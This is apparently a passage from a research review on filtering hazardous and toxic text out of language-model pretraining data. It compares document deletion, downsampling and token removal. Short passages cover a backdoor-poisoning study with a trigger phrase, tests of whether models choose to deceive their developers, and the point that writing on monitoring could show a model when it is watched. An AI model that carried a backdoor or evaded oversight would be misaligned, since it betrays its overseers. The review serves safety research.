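The filters in *Deep Ignorance* deleted a lot of harmless text. They removed a news story about oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant of the coronavirus. Even the weak filter removed a study of blood cells from patients with hepatitis B and a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease, a bowel condition. Most of the deleted posts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, were probably false alarms.

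General tests are a poor guide to this kind of loss. The four tests averaged in the table cover academic subjects, everyday physical reasoning, reading and common sense, so a model could lose much of its knowledge of hepatitis without its average changing. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on any harmless test at the threshold they chose, but when they made their filter more aggressive, scores on chemistry and biology questions fell most.

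Deletion is also wasteful when the hazard is a small part of a document, as in the Eastmere article, where only one short paragraph is technical.

Filters for offensive language also change who appears in the corpus. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted how many mentions of named people each of seven filters would remove from samples of Common Crawl. One filter, which deletes any sentence containing a word from a list of mostly sexual and obscene terms, removed 4.2 percent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of mentions of Western men. Among people from formerly colonized countries and certain minorities in Western countries, it removed 3.0 percent of mentions of women and 1.6 percent of mentions of men. For each of the five filters designed to catch harmful text, the group that lost the most was a group of women.

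Some of this comes from what the filters are meant to remove. Among Western women, the most commonly filtered occupation was pornographic actor. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text is not necessarily bad, but doing so still reduces women's share of the corpus. They counted only people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database, so the effect on everyone else is unknown. The absolute percentages are also small, all below 1 percent for the classifiers.

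The filters also differed in what they flagged as harmful. One toxicity classifier flagged only 35.8 percent of the sentences that another flagged. Quality filters can't replace toxicity filters either. One that kept text resembling Wikipedia removed 15 percent of sentences but left more than 90 percent of the toxic ones.

### Why might a model need bad text?

Some researchers argue that deleting flagged documents can make a model less safe, even when the filter makes no mistakes. The idea goes back at least to 2023, when Longpre and colleagues filtered toxic text out of a pretraining corpus. Their models produced less toxic text, but were worse at recognizing it and at most kinds of question answering.

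In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined models after post-training, the later stages of training in which developers shape a model's behaviour. They suspected that a model with a clear internal concept of toxicity would be easier to correct than one with a vague concept.

Their argument starts from how networks store concepts. A common theory is that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of a concept i by its largest overlap with any other concept j:

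Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length 1. The result is 0 if the concept is at right angles to every other and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. If toxicity overlaps heavily with informal speech, for example, suppressing one also suppresses the other. In very small artificial networks, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and adding examples of them reduced the overlap.

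The team then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter language model, on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content. The 4chan posts made up between 0 and 25 percent of the training data. Without steering, adding 4chan data made the models more toxic, as expected. The team then tried steering, which pushes a model's internal activity away from the toxicity direction while it writes. The table compares the clean model with the one that worked best, which had 10 percent 4chan data. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and lower is better in every column.

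| Training data | Steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on ordinary web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. Weak steering made it less toxic than the clean model and barely raised its loss on ordinary text. Strong steering reduced toxicity much further but damaged general ability, especially in the 4chan model. Above 10 percent 4chan data, toxicity under steering began to rise again, although it stayed below that of the clean model.

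The benefit also appeared after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Toxicity on ToxiGen fell to 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the 10 percent model. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers left them much closer, at 39.3 and 37.6. With strong steering, attack prompts got harmful answers from the clean model 46 percent of the time and from the 10 percent model 38.5 percent of the time. Without steering, the rate was at least 80 percent for both.

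These were small models trained on at most 26 billion tokens. Because Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant, the 4chan models also saw more text overall, which might account for some of the difference. They deliberately chose 25 percent as an exaggerated amount of 4chan text, and they advise developers to find the right amount by experiment. Steering also offers little protection for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can leave the steering out, and without steering the 4chan model is more toxic than the one trained only on clean text.

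### Knowledge and propensity

Deletion worked well in *Deep Ignorance*, even though models can benefit from bad text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the effect of deletion depends on the kind of harm. Toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests are propensities that require only a certain style of response, which a model can learn from very little text or put together from ordinary language. A laboratory method is precise knowledge that a model can get only from the few documents that contain it. Under this hypothesis, deletion can provide a lasting safeguard against unwanted knowledge but not against unwanted propensities.

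To test the second half, O'Brien and colleagues took two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on unfiltered text and the other on text filtered for harmful content. Maini and colleagues had already found in that paper that filtering could leave a model more open to some attacks. O'Brien and colleagues attacked both models in several ways and used GPT-4o to grade the replies to 250 harmful requests.

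The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts that began with examples of harmful requests and compliant answers. The hypothesis predicts this, since such examples demonstrate a style of response without teaching the model any fact it will need.

The contrast with the biology results is suggestive, but the two experiments differ in more than the kind of harm. The biology models were four times as large and had no chat training, and the team judged them by multiple-choice questions instead of written replies. A cleaner test would delete both kinds of text from the same corpus and test the resulting models with the same attacks.

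### Later tests of the hypothesis

Chen and colleagues suggested deleting documents that describe or encourage misbehaviour by AI systems, so that models would be less likely to imitate it. Tice, Radmard, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) tried a broad version of this in *Alignment Pretraining*. Their filter deleted most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent machines and creatures, together 9.3 percent of pretraining documents. They again used models with 6.9 billion parameters and asked each to choose between a safe and an unsafe action in thousands of invented situations, such as whether to deceive its developers.

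| Training data | Unsafe choices, main questions | Unsafe choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion deleted | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Deletion clearly reduced a propensity here, at least before post-training. Keeping every document and adding stories that set good examples worked far better, even though the stories made up only about 1 percent of the training data. The stories covered situations like those in the main questions, but the improvement extended to the held-out questions, for which the team had written no stories.

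Tice and colleagues suggest that the model's filtered training data hardly ever showed an AI facing such a choice. Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers the harmful action and decides against it, so they contain the same temptations the filter removes.

After post-training, the results came closer to those of Li and colleagues. The model trained on extra stories of AI behaving badly made fewer unsafe choices than the unfiltered one. Timing seems to matter, because some models given bad examples only late in base training stayed worse after post-training. The team trained one model per condition and measured behaviour with simple two-way choices, so these finer comparisons are tentative.

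Deletion also worked on a base model in a smaller experiment. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes small models trained on a corpus in which 3.39 percent of sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting those sentences reduced the models' social bias significantly and their performance slightly. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance just as much but reduced bias less, so the improvement came from removing the toxic text, not from shrinking the corpus. Having a large model rewrite the toxic sentences reduced bias surprisingly little.

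In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators still produced unsafe images after training on none that the safety filter considered unsafe. The rate was 9.6 percent with a text-reading component built for safety, and 23.1 percent in a test that used real training images instead of synthetic ones. Further training on only safe images raised the rate for every model. An image generator may be able to combine harmless parts into an unsafe picture, much as a language model can combine ordinary words into an insult.

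These results support a narrower claim about propensities than the original hypothesis. Deleting bad examples can improve a base model's behaviour, but the improvement may be incomplete, and later training can shrink or reverse it. For knowledge, the protein study supports the idea that models need the specific documents. When Maiwald and colleagues deleted only some virus families, the models mostly kept their ability on the others. The study also shows that a model stays ignorant only as long as the missing data is unavailable.

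Both kinds of harm can also occur in one model. A developer who deletes hazardous biology may still want the model to recognize and refuse questions about it, but Rathi and Radford found that deleting whole documents made refusal harder to teach than removing only the relevant tokens. Tice and colleagues see a similar overlap in writing about AI. A detailed paper on how developers monitor a model's reasoning could give the model precise knowledge of when someone is watching, while a story about a deceptive robot mostly shapes how the model behaves. They suggest deleting the most harmful material, rewriting other accounts of misbehaviour with more context, and adding good examples.

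## How much does a model still learn if hazardous documents are only made rarer?

Developers who don't want to drop flagged documents can show them to the model less often or give each one less weight in training. Both treatments save some harmless text but leave hazardous facts in the corpus at a lower frequency. The protection this gives depends on how many documents a model needs to learn a fact. In studies of harmless facts, models learned some from a few dozen documents or fewer, and larger models needed fewer than small ones. A search found no experiments that downsampled hazardous knowledge.

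### One document in ten, or every document at a tenth

Training on a document produces a gradient, a list of small changes to the model's parameters that would make the document easier to predict. Call it g. A keep rate of k and a loss weight of k have the same influence on average because the expected gradient is the same:

Downsampling: k × g + (1 − k) × 0 = kg

Loss weighting: kg

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Upsample or Upweight?* that sampling and weighting are equivalent if every update to the model uses the whole dataset. In practice, each update uses a small random batch, so the two methods differ in variance, which is how much the gradient changes from one batch to the next. The team trained translation models on 56 million Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 Romanian ones, and increased the influence of the Romanian pairs by either showing them more often or giving them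 a larger weight. The variance in gradient size was 0.62 when the pairs were shown more often and 2.25 when they were given a larger weight. Showing them more often also made the model learn faster, though with a higher risk of overfitting, and with enough training both methods reached the same loss. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (2020) gives a similar analysis for datasets that over-represent one group.

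Those results are about making rare text count for more. Showing a Romanian sentence ten times gives ten ordinary updates, while giving it a weight of ten produces one very large update. The comparison reverses for flagged text, which should count for less. Training on ten flagged documents with a weight of 0.1 gives ten small updates, while a keep rate of 10 percent gives, on average, one ordinary update and nine skipped documents. Loss weighting is therefore the steadier way to make text count for less, although it takes as much computation as training on the documents in full.

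For hazardous text, it matters more whether the model ever sees a given document. A single draw at a 10 percent keep rate removes a document nine times out of ten. If the developer draws again on each of four passes through the corpus, the document has a 34 percent chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.9⁴). If a paper has 30 copies on the web and the developer draws separately for each, the chance that at least one survives is 96 percent (1 − 0.9³⁰).

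Deciding at random whether to keep or remove each group of copies as a whole avoids this. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) did this with near-duplicates in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, so that their small experimental corpus would have the same pattern of repetition as the large one. The method would also suit a developer who wants a 10 percent keep rate to remove 90 percent of hazardous papers completely.

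### Counting the exposures

A fact usually appears in several different documents, and the classifier will miss some of them. Suppose N documents contain the fact, the classifier's recall on those documents is r, and the keep rate is k. The N(1 − r) documents that the classifier misses all stay in the corpus, along with a fraction k of the Nr documents that it flags. In one pass, the model meets the fact this many times on average:

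Exposures = N[(1 − r) + kr]

If 400 documents describe the method in the Eastmere article and the classifier's recall is 95 percent, it flags 380 of them and misses 20. Deleting the flagged documents leaves those 20 in the corpus. Keeping 10 percent of the flagged documents leaves another 38, for a total of 58.

The number of kept documents equals the number of missed ones when the keep rate k is (1 − r)/r, about 5 percent here. Below that rate, most of the remaining exposures come from documents the classifier missed, and a better classifier would help more than a lower keep rate. Above it, most come from documents the developer chose to keep.

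| Recall | Exposures with deletion | 5% keep rate | 10% keep rate | 20% keep rate | Keep rate at which kept documents equal misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 96 | 112 | 144 | 25% |
| 95% | 20 | 39 | 58 | 96 | 5.3% |
| 99% | 4 | 24 | 44 | 83 | 1.0% |

Keeping some of the flagged documents reduces safety more when the classifier is good. At 80 percent recall, keeping a tenth of them raises the exposures by 40 percent, from 80 to 112. At 99 percent recall, it raises them elevenfold. A developer with a weak classifier loses little by downsampling instead of deleting, but only because deletion wouldn't have removed much of the hazard either.

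The formula uses the classifier's recall on documents that contain one particular fact, which may be far from its overall recall. If specialists describe a method in terms that were rare in the classifier's training data, it could miss most of the relevant papers while scoring well on average.

Giving flagged documents a negative weight doesn't solve the problem of documents the classifier misses either. Glarou and Jaggi, who trained models to get worse at predicting removed medical text, point out that missed documents stay in ordinary training and are absent from the set used for suppression. Suppression can counteract them only if its effect spreads beyond the documents in that set. Glarou and Jaggi also expect suppression without filtering to work less well in larger models, which may have room to keep the knowledge despite the opposing updates.

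### Repetition for quality can cancel the treatment

Developers already vary how often documents appear, usually to repeat the best ones. Fang and colleagues tested this by cutting a 3.8-trillion-token corpus down to 138 billion tokens in several ways and training a 7-billion-parameter model on each result. The model trained on a random selection averaged 44.4 on 22 tasks. The model trained on one copy of each of the best documents averaged 46.1, and the one trained on up to four copies of a document, with more copies of better ones, averaged 46.0.

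Repetition was more useful when good text was scarce. With a starting pool of only 280 billion tokens, many of them duplicates, repeating documents on a sliding scale of up to five copies gave an average score of 41.2, compared with 40.4 for using about three copies of everything. In a separate experiment, ten passes over a strictly filtered corpus beat one pass over the original corpus, which was ten times larger, once the team adjusted the training settings to limit overfitting.

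*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the same idea in a full-scale open model. Its developers sorted web pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality bands, then used a separate curve for each topic to set how often each band appears. In their example, the worst 40 percent of pages are left out and the best 5 percent appear seven times, the maximum allowed. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a corpus weighted by number of duplicates, as an indirect sign of quality. A web document that originally had two to five copies counts three times, and one with more than 1,000 copies counts ten times.

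This repetition can also multiply well-written virology papers that the hazard classifier missed, since nothing has made them rarer. With the eightfold repetition that the Nemotron-CC team tried for its best pages, the 20 missed papers in the example become 160 exposures. If the 38 kept papers are also repeated eight times, they add 304, for a total of 464. The model would then be exposed to the method more often than in a single pass through the untreated corpus, which had 400 papers on it.

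Developers therefore have to set the repetition rate and the keep rate together. A page that Olmo 3's curve repeats seven times would appear 0.7 times on average with a 10 percent keep rate. Reducing that to 0.1 would require a keep rate of about 1.4 percent. Repetition and harm labels already occur together in the corpus that Minder and colleagues labelled, which comes from Olmo 3's data. Each repeat of a harmful page there got its own newly written comment.

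### What can a model learn from a few dozen documents?

Whether 20, 58 or 160 exposures are dangerous depends on how models learn rare facts. In an early large study, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55 percent when there were around 10,000.

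On a second set of questions, people who could read the background text did best on those with the fewest relevant documents, so rare facts were not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model with and without the relevant documents for selected questions. Removing them greatly reduced accuracy on questions that had many such documents but made little difference on questions that had few, because the original model had already got most of those wrong.

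If BLOOM's accuracy rose by the same amount with each tenfold increase in documents, every tenfold cut would lower it by about 10 percentage points. Cutting 400 documents to 58 would then lower accuracy by about 8 points, and cutting them to 20 would lower it by about 13, which are modest drops for removing most of the text. This estimate is rough, and the document counts are too high. Only a third of the documents in a hand-checked sample contained enough information to answer the question, so BLOOM may have learned some facts from even fewer relevant documents than these counts suggest.

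In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, into the continued training of OLMo models, the predecessors of Olmo 3. Each time a passage appeared, the model's probability of correctly completing the passage's facts jumped, then faded over the following training steps. The jumps were larger in a 7-billion-parameter model than in a 1-billion-parameter model.

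This suggests that downsampling limits learning in two ways. The model makes fewer gains, and each gain has longer to fade before the next. If the gaps are long enough, the gains may never build up.

### Does a larger corpus dilute the hazard?

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested dilution directly in *Hubble* by inserting biographies, book passages and test questions between 1 and 256 times into training corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. With the same number of copies, models trained on the larger corpus memorized less of the inserted text. Larger models memorized text from fewer copies.

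In the smaller corpus, an 8-billion-parameter model that had seen a biography only 16 times could pick out a missing detail almost every time if the prompt supplied most of the other details. It did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name. A specialist who knows most of a method and needs one step is closer to the first situation.

A corpus of 100 billion tokens is small by current standards. If frequency were all that mattered, 16 copies in that corpus would correspond to 2,400 in one of 15 trillion tokens, and 58 exposures would be very few. This is the best evidence for downsampling, although models trained on 15 trillion tokens often have many more than 8 billion parameters and so may need fewer copies.

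Downsampling may reduce word-for-word copying more than it reduces knowledge. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) reports an earlier finding that a model generates a passage about 1,000 times more often if it appeared 10 times in the training data than if it appeared once. A developer worried about private records or copyrighted text could therefore gain a lot from a low keep rate. Reducing copying helps less with a hazardous method, because an attacker doesn't need the original wording. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, models trained on varied paraphrases of a biography could still give the facts. At high repetition, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better at giving the facts from the name alone than one trained on exact copies.

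In some cases, the number of documents may matter more than their share of the corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents that taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 on every model from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens.

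This may be partly because larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. But Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the attack still worked about equally well. That is hard to reconcile with the results on biographies. The results probably differ because all 250 documents in the attack teach the same simple rule, and no other document mentions the trigger. A laboratory method, by contrast, has many parts, and different papers describe it in different words alongside a lot of related biology.

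If models learn hazardous knowledge the way they learned the trigger, a developer would need to limit the number of hazardous documents left in the corpus, so the keep rate would have to fall as the corpus grew. If they learn it the way they learned the biographies, adding harmless text would provide some of the protection. The experiments don't settle which is closer, and they don't show that 100 documents describing a virology method would be safe or that 250 would be unsafe.

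### Is there a frequency below which a model learns nothing?

Downsampling would be much more attractive if models learned a fact only when it appeared above some minimum frequency. Gu, Lyu and colleagues found such a threshold in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025). They mixed invented biographies with educational web pages and asked models to complete details such as a person's birth city. A model with 410 million parameters got almost nothing right even when biographies made up 30 percent of its training data, but got about 80 percent right when they made up 40 percent.

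Longer training barely helped below the threshold. In one run, a 70-million-parameter model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still learned almost none of them. Since 16 exposures were plenty for another model, exposure counts alone are an unreliable guide to how much a model learns.

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by limited capacity. A small model can't store everything, so training uses its capacity where that reduces the total loss most. Learning a rare fact reduces the loss only slightly, and until the fact is common enough, the same capacity does more good on ordinary web text. Their theory predicts how the threshold frequency f depends on model size M:

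f ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

Here α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. In their experiments the full exponent was about 1.15, so a model 10 times as large has a threshold about 14 times lower. A 10 percent keep rate makes a fact 10 times rarer, but a model only about seven times as large would cancel the benefit. Using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how common a fact is, the team also found that thresholds fell with size in the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, at a different rate in each.

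A developer who chose a keep rate by testing small models could therefore wrongly conclude that the rate was safe, because a small model might learn nothing at that rate while the full-sized one learned the method. Gu and colleagues give a similar, more general warning about using small models to choose training data.

Their work also shows that downsampling can backfire. The 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from the full set of biographies. When they discarded a random part of the set but let the rest fill the same share of the training data, each remaining biography appeared more often, and the model got 24 percent of the details right with a quarter of the biographies and 40 percent right with slightly more than half. Keeping only a fraction of the flagged documents doesn't have this effect if ordinary text replaces the rest. But a developer who removes flagged papers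 and then repeats the remaining science papers to meet a fixed quota would raise the frequency of every hazardous paper left among them.

Allen-Zhu and Li found a gentler decline in a 2024 part of the *Physics of Language Models* series. They trained models on invented biographies and measured how much information the models stored. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact and about 1 bit after 100, so a tenfold cut in exposures only roughly halved the knowledge stored.

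Those models were trained only on biographies. When junk made up seven of every eight training tokens, the amount of useful knowledge stored fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, but by a factor of only 1.3 at 1,000 exposures. Real hazardous papers make up much less than one-eighth of training data, which suggests that making them rarer could have a large effect. However, putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the drop from 20-fold to twofold, because models learned to recognize the valuable source. Scientific papers often have recognizable features, such as journal names and a standard layout, that might similarly help a model learn from the few that remain.

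### What does a keep rate save?

These thresholds are also the main argument for keeping some flagged text. Suppose 10,000 flagged documents explain a standard laboratory technique and 50 describe a dangerous use of it. Keeping 10 percent leaves about 1,000 of the first kind and 5 of the second. The model could then learn the technique well and the dangerous use badly or not at all, whereas deleting all the flagged documents would remove both kinds.

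The argument depends on the useful knowledge being common among flagged documents and rare elsewhere. Many harmless facts don't fit that description. If 50,000 documents explain how hepatitis B spreads and the classifier wrongly flags 2,000, deleting the flagged ones leaves 48,000, and keeping a random 10 percent of them leaves 48,200. The model will learn the fact either way. A useful fact that appears in only 50 documents, all flagged, is thinned out just as much as the dangerous one, because the draw is random.

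A 10 percent keep rate also removes nine out of ten of the harmless documents that the classifier flags by mistake. Raising the rate saves more of them but lets through hazardous documents in the same proportion. Setting different rates by classifier score improves this trade-off only if higher scores mean more hazard. When Minder and colleagues had a stronger model reassess documents that their classifier had scored 3 or 4 out of 5, it gave lower scores to 85 percent of the threes and 98 percent of the fours. Keeping fewer fours than threes would have meant relying on a ranking that was mostly wrong about severity.

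### Tests on harmful text

In the closest test on language models, which concerned behaviour rather than knowledge, Tice and colleagues deleted most writing about AI from the training data and, separately, added stories of AI behaving badly. They didn't train a model on half or a tenth of the natural text, so their results don't show the effect of keeping only a fraction of it. Keeping 10 percent might give most of the benefit of deletion, or hardly any.

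The extra stories also differ from the web text that a keep rate would thin out. They closely matched the situations in the main questions and made no difference on the held-out questions, so one cannot simply join the results for deleted, ordinary and extra text into a curve.

Tice and colleagues found that stories added only in the last tenth of base training changed the base model's choices more than stories spread over the whole run, even though they contained about a tenth as many tokens. Wei and colleagues saw a similar pattern with facts. Their 1-billion-parameter models didn't retain text that appeared only in the first quarter of training, and retained more than usual when it appeared only in the last quarter. A developer who keeps some flagged documents would therefore do better to show them early and delete them from the annealing data. The tests can't rule out traces of the early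 text, since Wei and colleagues treat their measurements as a lower limit on what a model has memorized.

*No Safe Dose* varied the share of harmful data used to train image generators, and the models produced more unsafe images as that share rose. This may be weak evidence about whether a language model can still reconstruct a laboratory method when hazardous documents are rarer.

Rathi and Radford added errors to the labels in their medical filtering experiments, which is relevant to misses and false alarms but doesn't test a keep rate. A direct test would need the same corpus at several keep rates, such as 0, 1, 5, 10 and 100 percent, with a known number of documents for each fact. It would also need at least two model sizes, because a large model may learn a fact at a keep rate that prevents a small model from learning it.

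## What can a model still learn when only the hazardous passages are removed?

Removing passages instead of whole documents keeps the harmless text around them. It can also suppress a subject more thoroughly, because it removes short passages from documents that a document filter would keep. In experiments by Rathi and Radford, it made models far worse at medicine but only slightly worse at biology. The approach needs a classifier that finds nearly every relevant passage. Even then, a model can still learn from the remaining text that a method exists, who developed it and what it achieved. Models can also infer some facts that no training document states, although so far they do this unreliably.

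### Labelling tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford wanted to remove medical knowledge from their models, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping knowledge of biology, the most closely related field. Their definition of medicine included symptoms, treatments, medical devices, human physiology and virology, but excluded public health, psychology, and genetics with no medical use.

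A token-level classifier found medical tokens in about 77 percent of the documents in FineWeb-Edu. A second classifier, which judged whole documents, flagged 18 percent of all documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Deleting the flagged documents would therefore discard a lot of harmless text and still leave medical tokens in most of the others.

Training a token classifier requires examples in which every token has a label. The pair produced these with a sparse autoencoder, a tool for interpreting the inner workings of a language model. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers in which many concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each list using only a few features at a time from a large set. Many of these features respond to one recognizable topic, such as health.

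The labelling had three steps:

1. They took an existing sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. One Claude model described each of its roughly 16,000 features, and another picked out the medical ones. After dropping features with unreliable descriptions, they had 600.
2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of the 600 features were unusually active on it (four standard deviations above average).
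3. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which any of the features was active at all, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified. This step catches whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter" instead of just "catheter".

They then used these labels to train a much smaller classifier for the whole corpus. It combines a language model that reads left to right with one that reads right to left, because the words on both sides of "virus" help show whether it means a pathogen or a computer program. The final version, with 224 million parameters, had an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages, compared with 0.812 for a classifier built on the larger, general-purpose ModernBERT.

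### Masking and removal

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on four versions of the corpus. One was unfiltered, and one had the medical documents deleted. In the third, they masked the loss on medical tokens but left the tokens readable. In the fourth, which they call removal, they masked the loss and replaced each medical token with a hidden marker.

They measured the effect as a compute slowdown:

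Slowdown = (compute used to train the filtered model) / (compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well)

The slowdown grew with model size under both methods, reaching around 30 with document deletion and over 7,000 with token removal for the largest models. Training text grew in step with model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the size. A slowdown of 30 therefore means the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters. No model in the series was that small, so the 7,000 figure probably involves extending the trend line.

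To compare the side effects, the pair trained 521-million-parameter models with 3 to 50 percent of all tokens filtered out. When both methods reduced performance on medicine equally, filtering tokens reduced performance on biology less than deleting documents did. The largest token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly below the unfiltered model on biology, with no loss in other subjects.

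The difference also appeared in written answers from the largest models, which the pair had trained to chat. Asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food. The model trained without medical documents also mentioned food poisoning but named the wrong microbes. The model trained with masking cited bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the one trained with removal described botulism as the formation of a new cell, neither expressing any doubt. Claude judged answers from token-filtered models correct roughly 10 to 20 times less often than answers from the unfiltered one.

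### How quickly does the knowledge come back?

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models on medical papers from the PubMed database until the models predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. They did the same with a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of a subject. For the largest models, reaching that level took 1.5 times as many tokens after document deletion as after RMU, 3 times as many after masking, and 13 times as many after removal.

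Removal was therefore about four times as durable as masking. This is probably because a model trained with masking still learns to use medical words to predict the harmless words that follow, and fine-tuning can build on that knowledge. After removal, the model has to learn what those words mean from scratch.

Glarou and Jaggi built their own version of token removal and found a smaller advantage. With about 1 billion parameters, and 20 percent of tokens filtered out by either method, their models compared as follows:

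| Change from the unfiltered model | Document deletion | Token removal |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in loss on medical questions | 1.27 | 3.04 |
| Increase in loss on biology questions | 0.44 | 1.01 |
| Fine-tuning tokens needed to match it on PubMed text | 100,000 | 230,000 |

Removing the same share of text token by token more than doubled the damage to both medicine and biology. This is consistent with Rathi and Radford, who compared the methods at equal damage to medicine. So a developer who wants to preserve biology has to filter out a smaller share of tokens rather than use the extra precision to suppress medicine further.

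The amounts of fine-tuning are also tiny compared with the roughly 20 billion tokens the 1-billion-parameter model had already trained on. A fine-tuning set of 230,000 tokens is about the length of two novels. But predicting medical papers well is easier than knowing medicine, because a model can get partway there by learning their style and vocabulary. When Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned models of their two largest sizes for much longer, those trained with token removal still did worse on medical questions than those trained with document deletion.

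### Can a model refuse questions it knows nothing about?

People will still ask medical questions of a model that has no medical knowledge, and a confident wrong answer may be worse than no answer. Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both.

The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, but did not refuse ordinary requests notably more often. The model trained with masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model trained with document deletion refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, so it had not learned to tell them apart. It did better in a second version of the test, where a refusal was a single special token instead of a sentence.

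These results seem to conflict with the evidence that models need some toxic text to learn to avoid it. Rathi and Radford attribute the difference to word familiarity. Token removal leaves medical words unfamiliar, so the model can learn to refuse questions that contain unfamiliar words. Insults consist of familiar words, so a model that has rarely seen abuse can't recognize them this way.

The same explanation implies a limit, which the pair confirmed by testing how well the models' internal activity separates topics. Models trained with token filtering could distinguish medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered model, but they were much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all virology questions, but would struggle to make it refuse only the dangerous ones.

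*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) gives evidence that selective refusal needs knowledge. Its models, which had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, were trained on hazardous sentences with a special marker attached and then learned to refuse questions about them. Those that still knew more of the hazardous subject refused more selectively. The two findings are compatible if ignorance is enough for refusing a whole subject, but refusing only the hazardous questions within it requires knowledge of both its hazardous and harmless parts. Hazardous biology often calls for such selective refusal, and a model capable of it also has the knowledge that an attacker wants.

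### What does a missed token cost?

Rathi and Radford's classifier already disagreed with the sparse autoencoder's labels on 11 percent of tokens. To see how much errors matter, they flipped some of the classifier's labels at random. If r is the share flipped, the new error rate is:

Error = 0.11 × (1 − r) + 0.89 × r

Flipping 10 percent of labels raises the error rate to about 19 percent. Small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and the effect levelled off at high error rates. The flips caused both misses and false alarms, but false alarms only remove additional text, so filtering must have become less effective mainly because medical tokens stayed in.

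A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold so that it removes more text, which worked better for larger models. An aggressive filter removes nearly all of the medical text but leaves some of the harmless text it targets by mistake, and a large model can learn the harmless subjects from what is left. But among models of the same size, heavier filtering also made them worse at everything else.

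Filtering was about 10 times less effective when masking started 40 percent of the way through training instead of at the beginning. This weakens the case for showing flagged text early and removing it late. Small models may forget individual passages they saw early, as Wei and colleagues found, but models evidently retain more from early exposure to a whole subject.

Token classifiers can be trained on coarse labels, which helps when no sparse autoencoder has suitable features for a subject. The pair had Claude label whole sentences or documents, then gave each token the label of its sentence or document. Token classifiers trained on these labels were only slightly worse. Token classifiers also outperformed the weaker classifier whose labels they were trained on, whereas document classifiers did not.

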